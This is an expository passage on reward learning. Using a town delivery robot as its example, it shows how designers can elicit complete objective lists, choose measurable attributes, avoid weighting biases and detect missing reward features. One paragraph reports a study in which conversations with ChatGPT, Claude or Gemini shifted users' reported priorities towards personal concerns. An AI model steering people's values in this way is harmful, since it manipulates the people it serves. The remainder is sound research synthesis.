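The warning made the largest difference, and higher targets helped further. Category names added little beyond the warning. Students rated the added items about as highly as the original ones (7.23 and 7.28), which suggests that the warning did not push them into inventing filler. This evidence is limited because the students were rating items they had just made an effort to produce.

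In *Enhancing the elicitation of diverse decision objectives for public planning*, Haag, Zürcher and Lienert (2019) got less encouraging results outside the classroom when they surveyed 71 stakeholders online about wastewater planning in Switzerland. With simple brainstorming, people named only 3.3 objectives on average. Showing them category names or asking them to take other people's perspectives didn't help substantially, but a master list raised the average to 12. Business students may have more objectives to recall when thinking about their own careers than stakeholders do when thinking about wastewater, and the delivery robot is probably more like the wastewater case.

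For the robot, residents should first write a list alone, without examples. The interviewer should then tell them that most people miss about half of what they care about, and ask them to double the list. Next, the interviewer should offer category names and neighbours' viewpoints as prompts, which take little effort to try even if they don't always work. The master list should come last, so that it doesn't narrow what residents think of themselves. The designers should mark which items residents produced themselves and which they only ticked, because the ticked ones are easier to dismiss as suggested by the list.

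### Preferences that people build while answering

So far, "missing" has meant that the resident had a concern in mind but didn't mention it. Many psychologists doubt that this is the usual situation. They think people often have no settled preferences about unfamiliar things and construct them when asked. Carenini and Poole, who brought this research to the attention of AI researchers, repeat its claim that eliciting preferences is more like architecture than archaeology. Bond and colleagues (2010) allow for both possibilities, saying that people may recall objectives they already have or construct them from more general knowledge.

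Carenini and Poole conclude that the right way to ask people what they care about depends on how the answers will be used. To predict what people will buy, an interviewer should question them in conditions as close as possible to those in the shop, including the haste and bias. To help people decide well, the interviewer should make them face trade-offs, show them what their answers imply, and give them time. A reward for a delivery robot mainly calls for the second approach, because it will govern what the robot does to people for years. Yet researchers commonly judge learned rewards as if the aim were prediction, by testing how well they predict more answers of the same kind.

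This also affects attempts to ask fewer questions. A system could sort a resident into a group of similar people, ask a few questions and fill in the rest. Carenini and Poole accept that the resulting model might match the one a full interview would have produced. But the resident would not have thought the matter through, and might not understand or accept the robot's behaviour.

They are also wary of learning preferences from behaviour, since people switch between ways of choosing. A resident in a hurry might reject every route with more than two close passes and then take the fastest of the rest. A learner that assumes she chooses by a weighted sum of features will still find weights for her, but those weights won't describe how she values anything.

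If residents build their preferences during the interview, they have no finished list for the designers to recover, and the definition of a complete feature set must specify the time at which it is complete for the person. A list can still omit something that matters. The robot leaves ruts in a lawn whether or not its owner has thought about them, and he will probably mind when he sees them. A reasonable standard is the list a person still endorses after considering the question in several ways and returning to it later. The designers could repeat the interview after a week, vary the order of the prompts, and treat items that appear under only one order as doubtful.

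A chatbot interviewer can also influence people's answers. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people faced a conflict between personal advancement and a commitment to someone close. Some discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini as a "thinking partner", while a control group read fixed considerations that the same models generated. The conversations temporarily shifted people's reported priorities towards personal concerns. If a town used a chatbot to interview residents, they might therefore say more about their own convenience and less about their neighbours.

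### Language models as a source of objectives

A language model can also write a list itself. In *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, Simon and Siebert (2025) compared such lists with those in six published decision analyses, on subjects from evacuating buildings to developing drugs. To get objectives from GPT-4o mini, they first used a plain one-sentence prompt, then one with a long explanation of what makes a good list and an instruction to leave out means objectives. They rated all twelve lists from 1 to 7 on nine properties, and at least one author of each original analysis reviewed the ratings.

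The individual objectives were good, with median scores of 6.25 for being understandable and 5 for being measurable. But the sets of objectives scored badly, with medians of 2.75 for completeness and 2 for conciseness. Most lists had 20 items, many of them means objectives, and the long instructions barely helped.

Both lists for automated driving missed speed and comfort, although they included items such as minimising response time. The lists for evacuating buildings left out risks to rescuers and the effect on friends and relatives. The model did much better on energy decisions in the US Department of Defense (6 and 5.5 for completeness), and Simon and Siebert suspect this is because the experts had drawn that list from public documents. That would fit the worry that models miss local concerns. The experts' lists were also the standard, so a model would have got little credit for a concern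 the experts had overlooked.

Keeney, who saw two of the lists, called them "better than most individuals could create" but said neither should be used for a serious analysis. Both remarks are plausible, given how little most people list.

For two of the decisions, the researchers added Keeney's techniques for drawing out objectives to the prompt, along with an expert's criticism of the first attempt. This mostly tidied the lists, which shrank to six items with much less overlap. The completeness scores hardly changed, going from 3 to 4 in one case and from 5 to 4.5 in the other. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4o mini, so these scores are out of date. *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models* similarly found, for a different decision method, that the models helped substantially with collecting and structuring criteria but occasionally made mistakes in carrying out the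 method.

Simon and Siebert recommend that people brainstorm their own list before seeing one that a model has written separately, so that the model's list doesn't anchor them. People then merge the two lists and use the model to sharpen the wording, but they remove means objectives and duplicates themselves and check the result as a whole. In the delivery town, the model's list could be a quick first draft of the master list, to which the designers add whatever earlier residents have said.

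### Estimating what nobody has listed

When two groups have made their lists independently, the overlap between them gives a rough idea of how much is still missing. Suppose group A lists 20 concerns, group B lists 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Group A found 10 of group B's 15, or two thirds. If group B's items are a fair sample of all the concerns there are, group A found about two thirds of everything, and the total is

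N = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the groups have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25, which leaves about five unlisted.

*Estimating Omissions from Searches* traces the method to Petersen, who used it in 1896 to estimate the number of fish migrating into the Limfjord, and to Lincoln, who devised it independently in 1930 for waterfowl. Ecologists mark the animals they catch, release them, and count how many animals in the next catch are marked. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, used it to estimate how many articles two searches had both missed, and software engineers have used it to estimate how many requirements are still undiscovered. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, applied a related formula to 1,368 ideas for products and businesses. Nobody seems to have published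 such an estimate for decision objectives or for the features of a reward.

Someone has to judge whether two items are the same, and the estimate depends on that judgment. If a stricter reader finds 8 matches in the example instead of 10, the estimated total rises to 37.5 and the number unlisted to about 10. With 12 matches, the estimated total is 25 and two items are unlisted.

A more serious problem is that groups with similar outlooks think of the same things. Imagine that a town has 40 concerns, 20 of them obvious and 20 obscure. Each group names any obvious concern with a probability of 80% and any obscure one with a probability of 10%. On average, each group lists 18 concerns (16 obvious and 2 obscure), and they share

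20 × 0.8² + 20 × 0.1² = 13

The groups have found 23 concerns and missed 17, but the estimate of the total is 18 × 18 / 13 ≈ 25, which implies that they missed only two. The large overlap comes from the obvious concerns and gives almost no information about the obscure ones.

Groups with opposite outlooks make the estimate too high. If what is obvious to one group is obscure to the other, each still lists 18 items, but they share only about 3, and the estimate comes to about 100. Designers should therefore consider who was in the groups when they interpret the estimate. A low estimate from two groups of shoppers on the same street is a reason to talk to someone who lives elsewhere.

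A related approach is to keep interviewing people until new participants add no new objectives, a point researchers call saturation. Haag and colleagues found that five to nine participants were enough to produce all 30 to 38 objectives in each of their five planning decisions. However, their participants had help from a master list, and people who tick items on the same list will run out of new ones sooner.

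The Seagate interviews had no such list. Bond and colleagues published how many of the 12 executives named each objective, which is enough to calculate how many objectives a smaller group would have found. If k executives named an objective, a random group of s executives misses it with probability C(12 − k, s) / C(12, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s people from n. Adding up over the 39 objectives gives these averages:

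| Executives interviewed | Objectives found |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 6 | 35 |
| 9 | 38 |
| 12 | 39 |

Three interviews yield twice as many objectives as a single interview, and the last three together add about one more. Two random groups of six would have found about 35 objectives each and shared about 31, so the overlap formula gives a consistent estimated total of between 39 and 40.

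By either measure the list was nearly complete, but only as a list of what that company's executives would say. Keeney had asked the 12 executives about society as well as customers and shareholders, but only one named being a good corporate citizen, which the company's neighbours might have listed first.

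## Turning concerns into measurable features

A resident's list might include "deliver safely" and "don't wake people who work nights". A robot can't compute either until its designers choose a measure for it. Keeney and Gregory (2005), in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives*, complain that people usually give this step too little thought, and set out five properties a good measure, or "attribute", should have.

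### Five tests for a single measure

An attribute is unambiguous if each level clearly corresponds to a consequence, so that two people reading "level 3" picture the same thing. It is comprehensive if its levels cover the whole range of possible consequences for the objective and any value judgement hidden in it is reasonable. It is direct if it describes the consequence people care about rather than something connected with it. It is operational if people can obtain the data and can trade the attribute off against others. It is understandable if the people who make those trade-offs, or read about them, know what the levels mean.

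Suppose the delivery robot's designers are considering three measures of "safe delivery": the number of collisions with people, the smallest distance from any person during the trip, and the fear that passers-by report afterwards.

| Test | Collisions | Smallest distance | Reported fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Yes, once the designers define a collision | Yes | Only if each answer has a fixed meaning |
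| Comprehensive | No, it leaves out fright and counts a bruise like a broken hip | No, it leaves out speed and the number of people passed | No, it leaves out danger that nobody noticed |
| Direct | Mostly, for injury | No | Yes, for fright |
| Operational | Barely, because collisions are rare | Yes, the sensors record it | At a cost, because someone has to ask |
| Understandable | Yes | Yes in metres, less so in terms of harm | Yes |

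Because collisions are rare, counting them is a poor way to tell which of two routes is safer. A robot that hits someone once in every 1,000 trips on average still has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trips without a collision. The smallest distance can be measured on every trip, but it is the same for a trip with one pass at 90 centimetres and a trip with twenty.

No single measure passes all five tests, mainly because "safe delivery" combines two objectives, avoiding injury and avoiding fright. If the designers separate them, they can look for a measure of each. Reported fear would then no longer have to account for dangers people don't notice, though it would still be expensive to collect.

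### Natural, constructed and proxy attributes

A natural attribute is one that people already use and interpret the same way, such as minutes for a delay or euros for a cost. A constructed attribute is a scale that someone builds for a particular objective, usually by describing each level in words. The Apgar score for newborn babies is an example. A proxy attribute measures something connected with the objective. For example, the smallest distance can be a proxy for injury.

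Keeney and Gregory recommend choosing a natural attribute first, then a constructed one, and a proxy only as a last resort. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, give the same advice. They also say they know of no research on how the choice of attribute affects real decisions, so the recommended order rests largely on analysts' experience and on experiments with proxies.

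Fright has no natural unit, but the designers could construct a scale from what passers-by visibly do, and then ask residents how bad each level is:

| Level | The strongest reaction during the trip | How bad, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody reacts | 0 |
| 1 | Someone looks round or slows down | 2 |
| 2 | Someone stops or steps aside | 10 |
| 3 | Someone jumps back or cries out | 50 |
| 4 | Someone falls while getting out of the way | 100 |

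A linear reward that used the level numbers would treat the steps from 0 to 1 and from 3 to 4 as equally bad, but for these residents the step from 3 to 4 is 25 times as bad. The designers should therefore use the numbers in the last column as the feature. Concrete descriptions also help because, as Montibeller and von Winterfeldt describe, people tend to centre their answers on the middle of a scale and to use all its parts about equally often. If passers-by rated their fear from 0 to 4 with no descriptions, an average of 2 might reflect these tendencies more than their fear of the robot.

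### How people weigh a proxy

Robot designers are tempted to use proxies because sensors produce so many of them. But people asked to weigh a proxy must also work out how it relates to the real objective.

*Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues, 1987) tested whether people value a proxy consistently with the outcome it stands for. Each participant judged options for controlling pollution twice. In one set of judgements, the attributes were cost and the amount of illness that pollution caused. In the other, the level of emissions replaced illness. The researchers could calculate what a person's trade-off between cost and emissions should have been from that person's trade-off between cost and illness and the relation between emissions and illness.

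Nearly everyone gave emissions more weight than this calculation justified. This large bias led to substantially worse choices in a simulated policy decision.

For example, suppose a resident would wait six extra minutes for a delivery to spare someone a fright, and one in five of the robot's close passes frightens someone. Avoiding a close pass should then be worth a wait of 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 minutes. But if the designers ask about close passes directly, the resident may think that safety matters more than speed and say 2.5 minutes, about twice as much.

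*Preferences for Proxy Attributes* considers three explanations. People might replace the uncertain amount of illness with their best guess, replace it with the worst case, or ignore how the proxy relates to illness and answer from a general attitude about which objective matters more. The results strongly favoured the third. This is a problem for designers, because better information about how often close passes frighten people won't help a resident who answers this way.

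The study covered only one kind of problem and described outcomes to participants using two attributes. We expect the bias mainly in surveys that list feature values, because a resident who watches a video of the robot can react to the pass itself.

Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend avoiding proxies where possible. When a proxy is needed, they recommend building a model that connects it to the objective and asking people to weigh only the objective. In the delivery town, engineers would estimate how often a close pass frightens someone, and residents would say how much a fright matters. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, describe a similar division of labour between experts and the public in environmental decisions. They warn that lay people may then find it harder to grasp everything a broad objective includes.

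### Working back from fixed attributes to objectives

Sometimes the measures come first, as when a team inherits a robot and has to learn a reward from the dozen quantities its software already reports.

Butler, Dyer and Jia (2006), in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models*, studied what a person could do in this position. Instead of weighting the given attributes directly, the person names the objectives behind them, judges how well the attributes predict each objective, and then weighs the objectives. If vⱼ is the weight on objective j and bⱼᵢ is the effect of one unit of attribute i on that objective, then in the linear case the weight on the attribute is

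wᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼ bⱼᵢ

In the close-pass example, the two objectives are preventing frights and preventing injuries. Suppose one close pass in five frightens someone and one in a thousand injures someone. A resident would wait 6 minutes to prevent a fright and 300 minutes to prevent an injury. Preventing one close pass is then worth a wait of 6 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.001 = 1.5 minutes to that resident.

In simulations by Butler and colleagues, weighting the attributes through the objectives produced less error than weighting them directly, except when there were only a few attributes and objectives. That exception makes sense because, with two of each, going through the objectives takes six judgements instead of two, and each judgement can introduce error.

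The decision-makers were simulated, so the result depends on how much error the researchers assumed in each judgement. Real people also leave out about half of their objectives when they list them unaided. Still, the method can help designers find missing features, a benefit that a simulation of errors doesn't measure. If a resident names "being able to sleep during the day" and no attribute on the list predicts it, the list is missing a feature.

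### Tests for the whole set

Measures that are good individually can still form a bad set. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) gives five tests for a set of attributes. The set should be complete, covering every important aspect of the decision. It should be operational, meaning that people can use it to evaluate options and explain their choices. It should be decomposable, so that people can judge a few attributes at a time. It should also be non-redundant, so that no consequence counts twice, and as small as possible.

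These goals conflict. Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, notes that a set of objectives should include everything relevant yet stay as small as possible, and that structuring the set takes most of the time in real applications. Completeness also conflicts with being operational. The resident who feels that a robot on his lawn is trespassing has a real concern, but nobody can measure that feeling on each trip.

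Making features decomposable can make them harder to understand. Passing distance and passing speed are both easy to understand, but residents can't judge them separately, because they mind a pass at 1.5 metres much more when the robot is going fast. The designers could replace the two with one feature, distance divided by speed. A robot passing 1 metre away at 0.5 metres per second scores 2 seconds, and one passing 1.5 metres away at 3 metres per second scores half a second. The combined feature captures the danger of the fast pass, but residents will find "half a second" harder to interpret than a distance in metres.

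Removing redundant features can also leave gaps. Time on the shopping street mostly duplicates close passes, so a designer trying to avoid overlap would delete it. But if the street's café owners also dislike a machine rolling between their tables, deleting that feature leaves out their concern.

Marttunen and colleagues collected 61 real decision analyses about the environment and energy, which used between 3 and 51 lowest-level objectives, with a median of 13. In sets of more than 15 objectives, 41% of the weights were 0.02 or lower, while sets of up to five had no weights that small. Larger sets have smaller weights partly because the weights in a set must add up to 1. Even so, a learner with a few dozen answers has little chance of distinguishing a weight of 0.02 from zero.

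### Could the feature change the decision?

Keeney and Raiffa's book gives a test of importance for keeping a set of objectives small. An objective belongs in the set if leaving it out could change which option is best.

The designers can do this with simple arithmetic when the set of options is fixed. Under the weights in the first section, route B beats route A by 0.7. Suppose B crosses one lawn and A crosses none. Lawns can change the choice only if the penalty for one crossing is more than 0.7, the equivalent of three and a half minutes.

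Morton and Fasolo (2009), in *Behavioural decision theory for multi-criteria decision analysis*, apply similar reasoning to weights. If every flat in London is cramped, space should get a low weight in choosing between them, even if the buyer considers it very important. They think the question "how important is space?" is meaningless without a range, and refuse to answer such questions.

Testing objectives one at a time can mislead. If three minor concerns could each reduce B's lead of 0.7 by up to 0.3, no single concern could overturn it, but all three together could. Designers should therefore also test the discarded objectives as a group.

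The test is much harder to apply to a reward than to a single decision, because the reward will be used to score options that don't exist yet. Marttunen and colleagues distinguish between a local range, which runs from the worst to the best available alternative, and a global range, which runs from the worst to the best possible outcome. A robot that plans its own paths needs the global range, but its designers can only guess at it, and if they guess a wide enough range, every concern will pass the test.

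Whether lawn crossings vary enough to matter depends on which routes the robot finds, and it will find more routes across lawns if the reward ignores them. So a concern that never varied in the training comparisons may become important because the designers dropped it. Designers should ask how badly the robot could do on a concern if doing so saved it a few seconds, rather than how much the concern varied in training. If the worst case is alarming, they should keep the feature or impose a hard limit. For example, noise might be safe to drop if the robot had a quieter motor that couldn't exceed 40 decibels.

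Widening a feature's range should also change the weight people give it. If the range for close passes grows from 10 to 50, and each pass is equally bad, the whole range should matter five times as much relative to the other features. In the experiments in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993), people adjusted their weights too little. Designers can reduce this problem by asking about a definite amount, such as how many minutes people would give up to avoid one close pass.

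Designers who are unsure whether a feature matters are usually safer keeping it. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt point out that decision-makers can always give an unnecessary objective a weight of zero later, but people seldom do. Only 5% of the weights in the 61 analyses were zero, and most of those came from three cases. An unnecessary feature in a learned reward also requires extra comparisons and can pick up a false weight by chance. Further answers can correct a false weight, but not an omission.

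### Splitting a concern makes it count for more

Keeping every possible feature has another drawback, because people give a concern more total weight when it is split into more parts. In Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, people weighted sets of three objectives described by three to six attributes. The parts described in more detail received significantly higher weights with several weighting methods. Weber and colleagues suggest that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

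The effect was somewhat smaller for methods that derived the weights from judgements of whole options. These methods are the closest to reward learning from comparisons, which suggests that comparisons reduce the bias but don't remove it.

Pöyhönen gives figures from another experiment. When people weighed two objectives as wholes, the average weights were 0.47 and 0.53. When they instead weighed two parts of the first and four parts of the second, the weights on the parts added up to 0.36 and 0.64. Equal weights on all six parts would have given totals of 0.33 and 0.67, so the averages had moved most of the way toward equal weighting of the parts.

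That pattern fits the explanation in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) that people start from equal weights and adjust too little. The study's participants were electric utility employees who weighed environmental and economic attributes of plans for expanding the power system, so the problem isn't confined to students.

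Pöyhönen's explanation is that people mostly use the numbers to rank items. Suppose a resident gives 100 points to the most important item and ten fewer to each one after it. With speed at 100 and safety at 90, safety gets 47% of the total. If the designers replace safety with close passes, sudden stops and kerb crossings, the resident gives speed 100 and the other three 90, 80 and 70. The three safety items together now get 240 of the 340 points, or 71%, although the resident still ranks speed first.

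Group averages can exaggerate how widespread this bias is. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, show that averages tend towards equal weights and don't describe individuals. One person in the experiment above gave the second objective almost the same weight as a whole (0.77) as in parts (0.79). But individuals are biased too. According to Pöyhönen, dividing an attribute can lower a person's weight on it as well as raise it, so no standard correction will suit everyone.

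Warning people about the bias doesn't always prevent it. In *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008) instructed and trained local residents and students who were weighing objectives for regulating a lake and river system. Marttunen and colleagues list this among studies where the bias appeared even though people had been told to avoid it, and add that some of the students treated the task as an exercise in minimising the bias.

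Another remedy is to have people weight the broad objectives before they see the parts, and then divide each objective's weight among its parts. But people avoid giving broad objectives very high or very low weights, so the only part of one objective can get about as much weight as all six parts of another combined. Marttunen and colleagues found signs of this in the real cases.

For the robot, the designers can describe each concern in roughly equal detail, then ask some residents about the merged version and others about the split one. If safety's share changes a lot between the groups, the designers shouldn't rely on either figure. The number of features in the software can't affect what residents see when they compare films, but it can still affect a learner's starting guess.

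### The robot's concerns and their measures

The table below applies these tests to a robot that plans its own routes in a flat town. Some concerns work better as limits on the robot than as features in its reward.

| Concern | Measure | What the measure leaves out | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long wait | Duration in minutes (natural) | Whether anyone is at home to take the parcel | Keep |
| Injury | Expected injuries per 1,000 trips, from a model of passing distance and speed (natural, but a forecast) | Accidents the model doesn't foresee | Keep, and add a speed limit near people |
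| Fright | The five-level scale of reactions (constructed) | People who cross the road early or stay at home | Keep |
| Ruts in grass | Metres driven on grass (proxy) | How soft the ground is after rain | Keep until the robot has softer tyres |
| Trespass | Number of private gardens entered (proxy) | Whether the owner minds | Drop as a feature, and ban entry without the owner's consent |
| Noise for people who sleep by day | Seconds of motor noise near homes (proxy) | Who is asleep | Keep, unless a quieter motor makes the differences negligible |
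| Access for wheelchair users | Seconds spent blocking a dropped kerb (natural) | People who see the robot and turn back | Keep, even though current routes hardly differ |
| Staying off the shopping street | Minutes on the street (natural) | Whether the street is busy | Drop, because injury and fright cover it, after asking the café owners |
| Electricity use | Kilowatt-hours per trip (natural) | How the town generates its power | Drop while duration predicts it, and reconsider if the robot moves to a hilly district |

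## Comparisons and tests that can expose a missing feature

The table of concerns and measures is only the designers' best guess at what residents care about. Residents' choices can show that it is wrong if the designers show them outcomes that differ in ways the table doesn't list and look for answers that the listed features can't explain.

### What to show people and what they can answer

Residents who see only a table of durations and close passes can't object to lawn crossings, and their answers may be consistent enough to seem reassuring. If they see a film or detailed map of each route, concerns missing from the table can also affect their answers.

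People also need the numbers, because few viewers will count close passes correctly. The designers could show the films first and ask for a choice, then add the feature table and ask again, because a resident who reads the table first will probably watch for the things on it. Someone who switches from A to B after seeing the numbers may only have misjudged the duration. If they stay with A although B is better on every listed feature, the designers should find out what they saw in the film.

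Films can also leave out features that matter. When Merker and colleagues had a robot arm ask comparison questions, they showed people simulated paths. A real arm would need a filter to carry out arbitrary paths safely, and people would then see only acceptable behaviour. The researchers cite work in which rewards fitted to such data gave too high a score to behaviour that people reject. Simulation is therefore a good way to include bad outcomes, but a silent film doesn't reveal motor noise. Designers should list what their films can't convey and test those things with a real robot where it is safe.

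The outcomes also have to vary. If every filmed trip takes place on a dry afternoon, residents can't react to night-time noise or spray from puddles. The designers can change the hour, the weather, the surface and what the robot does at the door while keeping duration and close passes the same. A poor collection of outcomes can hide even a concern that is already listed. Merker and colleagues also taught an arm to carry a knife through a kitchen, but few of the paths they generated stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so comparisons that could have taught the arm to balance those two concerns were rare.

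A forced choice between routes A and B can't record that someone objects to both. If both routes cross a lawn, the crossing doesn't affect which one a resident picks, and a resident who dislikes both must still choose. Adding the answer "neither is acceptable" lets the resident report the objection. Designers should keep this answer separate from "no preference", which means that the routes are equally good or bad.

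The answer "I need to know more" is also useful because whatever the respondent asks about is a candidate feature. A resident might ask whether the children are at school at that hour, and a survey respondent might ask whether a patient has tried to stop drinking. Free-text reasons can also suggest features, and they take the respondent a few seconds to write. They are weaker evidence than the choices themselves, because people can give a sensible reason that had little to do with what they chose, but they are good enough for suggesting candidate features.

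### Why efficient questions can miss a concern

To save people's time, many systems use active learning, in which a program picks the next question according to how much it expects to learn from the answer. In preference learning, that usually means learning about the weights. With two equally likely candidate sets of weights, the expected information is

information = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

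where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures, in bits, how uncertain an answer with probability p is. In the first section, one candidate predicted that a resident would choose route B 45% of the time and the other predicted 67%. The average prediction is 56%, so the question is worth about 0.990 − 0.954 = 0.036 bits.

If two routes have equal listed features, both candidates predict 50%, so the expected information from comparing them is zero. A program that looks for the most informative question will ask about them last. Yet comparing two such routes is the best way to find out that a feature is missing from the list. The program also ignores unlisted differences when it chooses among the other pairs, so the routes in its questions will differ in lawns only by chance.

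In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) point out that active learning often relies on a "complete information assumption", that the system has all the information people explicitly use to decide. They tested what happens when this assumption fails by simulating people who chose by a weighted sum of features, some of which the learner couldn't see. They compared two active-learning methods with picking questions at random. As the number of missing features grew, the learned preferences became less accurate, and active learning's advantage over random questions after 30 comparisons shrank.

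These simulations measured how well the learner predicted answers, and didn't test whether either kind of question would have alerted a designer to the gap. Asking random questions doesn't solve the problem by itself, since a random pair of feature tables omits the same things as a carefully chosen one. But the result weakens the case for using every question to learn the weights of the listed features. Keswani and colleagues also cite evidence that data gathered by active learning is tied to the model used to select it and may suit other models poorly. Designers who later add a feature may find that their old comparisons rarely varied it.

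A simple precaution is to reserve a share of the questions, perhaps one in five, for pairs that the program would never choose.

### The matched-pair test

In a matched-pair test, people compare two outcomes that have the same value for every listed feature. The designers of the delivery robot might find two trips that each took 12 minutes and had 2 close passes, where only one trip crossed a lawn. Any reward that depends only on the listed features gives both trips the same score, whatever its weights or formula. If a resident reliably prefers one trip, the feature set is therefore incomplete for that resident.

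Suppose 100 residents each compare the two trips once and 65 prefer trip A. If everyone were indifferent and chose at random, the number choosing A would average 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. The result is therefore

z = (65 − 50) / 5 = 3

standard deviations above the average. A split at least this uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance about 0.35% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The result doesn't mean that 65 people care about lawns. If 30 people firmly prefer A and the other 70 toss a coin, about 65 will choose A.

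The designers should first rule out other explanations. People may favour whichever film is on the left, so the designers should swap the sides for half of the people. Real trips seldom match exactly, but a small mismatch is easy to allow for. If one trip is six seconds longer and each extra minute lowers the reward by 0.2, the rewards differ by 0.02 and the model predicts a split of 50.5% to 49.5%, which can't account for 65 out of 100. Testing many pairs is a more serious problem, because among 20 pairs to which everyone is indifferent, about one will pass the usual 5% threshold for significance by luck. The designers should therefore repeat any surprising result with new people.

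A preference between matched outcomes can also mean that a listed feature is a bad measure. Merker and colleagues describe a kitchen in which the "stove" feature is the distance to the centre of the cooktop. They note that the gripper can pass close to the stove's edge while this distance is still sizeable. Two paths with equal values of this feature could therefore look very different to a person in the kitchen. The designers would then need a better measure of a concern that is already on the list. They can't tell from the test which problem they have, or which of the many unlisted differences mattered, so they need to ask people for their reasons and then try further pairs that differ in only one suspected respect.

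Matched pairs don't work when respondents see only feature tables, because the two tables would be identical. In a kidney survey, the researchers would have to add information to each patient's description, such as a short case history, and let respondents decide whether it matters.

### Opposed preferences and repeated questions

A 50-50 split can come from firm, opposing preferences as well as from indifference. Suppose two routes match on every feature in the set, but only one crosses the park. If half of the residents enjoy seeing the robot there and half want the park left alone, their choices will split evenly, and the feature set can't express either preference.

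The designers have to ask the same people repeatedly to distinguish firm disagreement from indifference. An indifferent person who answers by tossing a coin has a 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%, chance of giving the same answer six times in a row. If all 100 residents were indifferent, about three would do this. If 60 residents each repeat their own answer every time, the park matters to many people, even if 30 of them are on each side.

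Boerstler and colleagues had people repeat the same kidney comparisons over two weeks, and found that individuals could be consistent even when the overall split was nearly even. In one comparison, 52.9% of all answers favoured the first patient and 47.1% the second, yet participants gave their own more common answer 86.4% of the time on average. The two patients differed on all five listed features, so this was not a matched pair. The measure slightly overstates consistency because it counts whichever answer turned out to be more common. Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would score about 59% on average, but that is still far below 86.4%.

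People may repeat an answer because they remember it. To make this less likely, Boerstler and colleagues swapped the patients' sides, shuffled the order of the features, and mixed the repeated comparisons with dozens of others. Films of routes are more memorable than tables, so it would be safer to vary the route as well. If a resident avoids the park in six different pairs, memory of a single film can't be the reason.

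### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the designers draw 60 matched pairs independently from the routes the robot might take, test a resident on each, and find no stable preference. The share p of such pairs in which the resident does have a stable preference could still be above zero. If it were p, the chance of missing all of them would be (1 − p)⁶⁰. Setting this equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

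With 95% confidence, then, the share is below about 5%. Getting the limit down to 1% would take about 300 pairs.

The calculation assumes that the test detects every stable preference among the pairs it includes. If it detects only 80% of them, the limit rises to about 6%. The designers also need enough repeats to avoid false alarms. If each pair is shown six times, an indifferent resident will answer about two of the 60 pairs the same way every time by chance, so the designers should retest any pair that looks stable. The test therefore requires at least 360 answers from one person. Boerstler and colleagues asked each person for 600 answers over ten sessions. In their first study, 17 of the 30 people gave all 600, as did 29 of the 82 in their second.

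The 5% limit applies only to the range of outcomes from which the designers drew the pairs. Sixty pairs filmed in dry weather are no evidence about puddles. The limit also concerns how common the gaps are, but a robot that plans its own routes may favour rare outcomes that score well. If lawns appear in 2% of the sampled pairs but offer a short cut, the robot could cross one on most of its trips. Designers therefore need to supplement the random pairs with deliberately awkward ones, including pairs that show the routes the current reward scores highest. The awkward pairs are more likely to expose a missing feature, but the 5% limit holds only for the random ones.

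### When no weights explain a correction

The matched-pair test needs specially built questions, but a robot can also look for signs of a missing feature in the ordinary corrections and demonstrations people give it. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, studied people who push a robot arm while it is moving. In their example, a woman pushes the arm because it is too close to her body, and her push also brings it a little closer to the table. The robot's feature list includes distance from the table but not distance from people, so a standard learner infers that she wants the arm near the table.

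Their test relies on the idea that people don't waste effort. If she had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed it straight down. The robot works out the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the listed features and compares it with the actual push:

confidence = k / (2 × (effort of the actual push − effort of the smallest push))

Here effort is the squared size of the push, and k is the number of dimensions in which a person can push (seven for an arm with seven joints). Suppose a push on such an arm takes 10 units of effort. If the smallest push with the same effect on the listed features would have taken 9 units, the confidence is 7/2 = 3.5. If 2 units would have been enough, the confidence is 7/16 ≈ 0.44, and the person was probably trying to change a feature that isn't listed.

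To interpret these numbers, Bobu and colleagues collected pushes from 12 people who were told which feature to correct. They then estimated how likely each level of confidence is when the push concerns a listed feature and when it doesn't. The robot uses these estimates to decide how far to change its weights, from the full change when the push clearly concerns a listed feature to none when it clearly doesn't.

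The extended version of the method, which Bobu and colleagues published in 2020, also handles complete demonstrations. The robot considers many combinations of weights and a confidence level β, and models the chance of a path as

P(path) ∝ exp(−β × cost of the path under those weights)

The method holds the overall size of the weights fixed, because doubling every weight and halving β would leave the predictions unchanged. If the path is nearly the best one under some set of weights, a high β fits well. If the path looks arbitrary under every set of weights, only low values of β fit, and the robot can stop and ask what the person meant.

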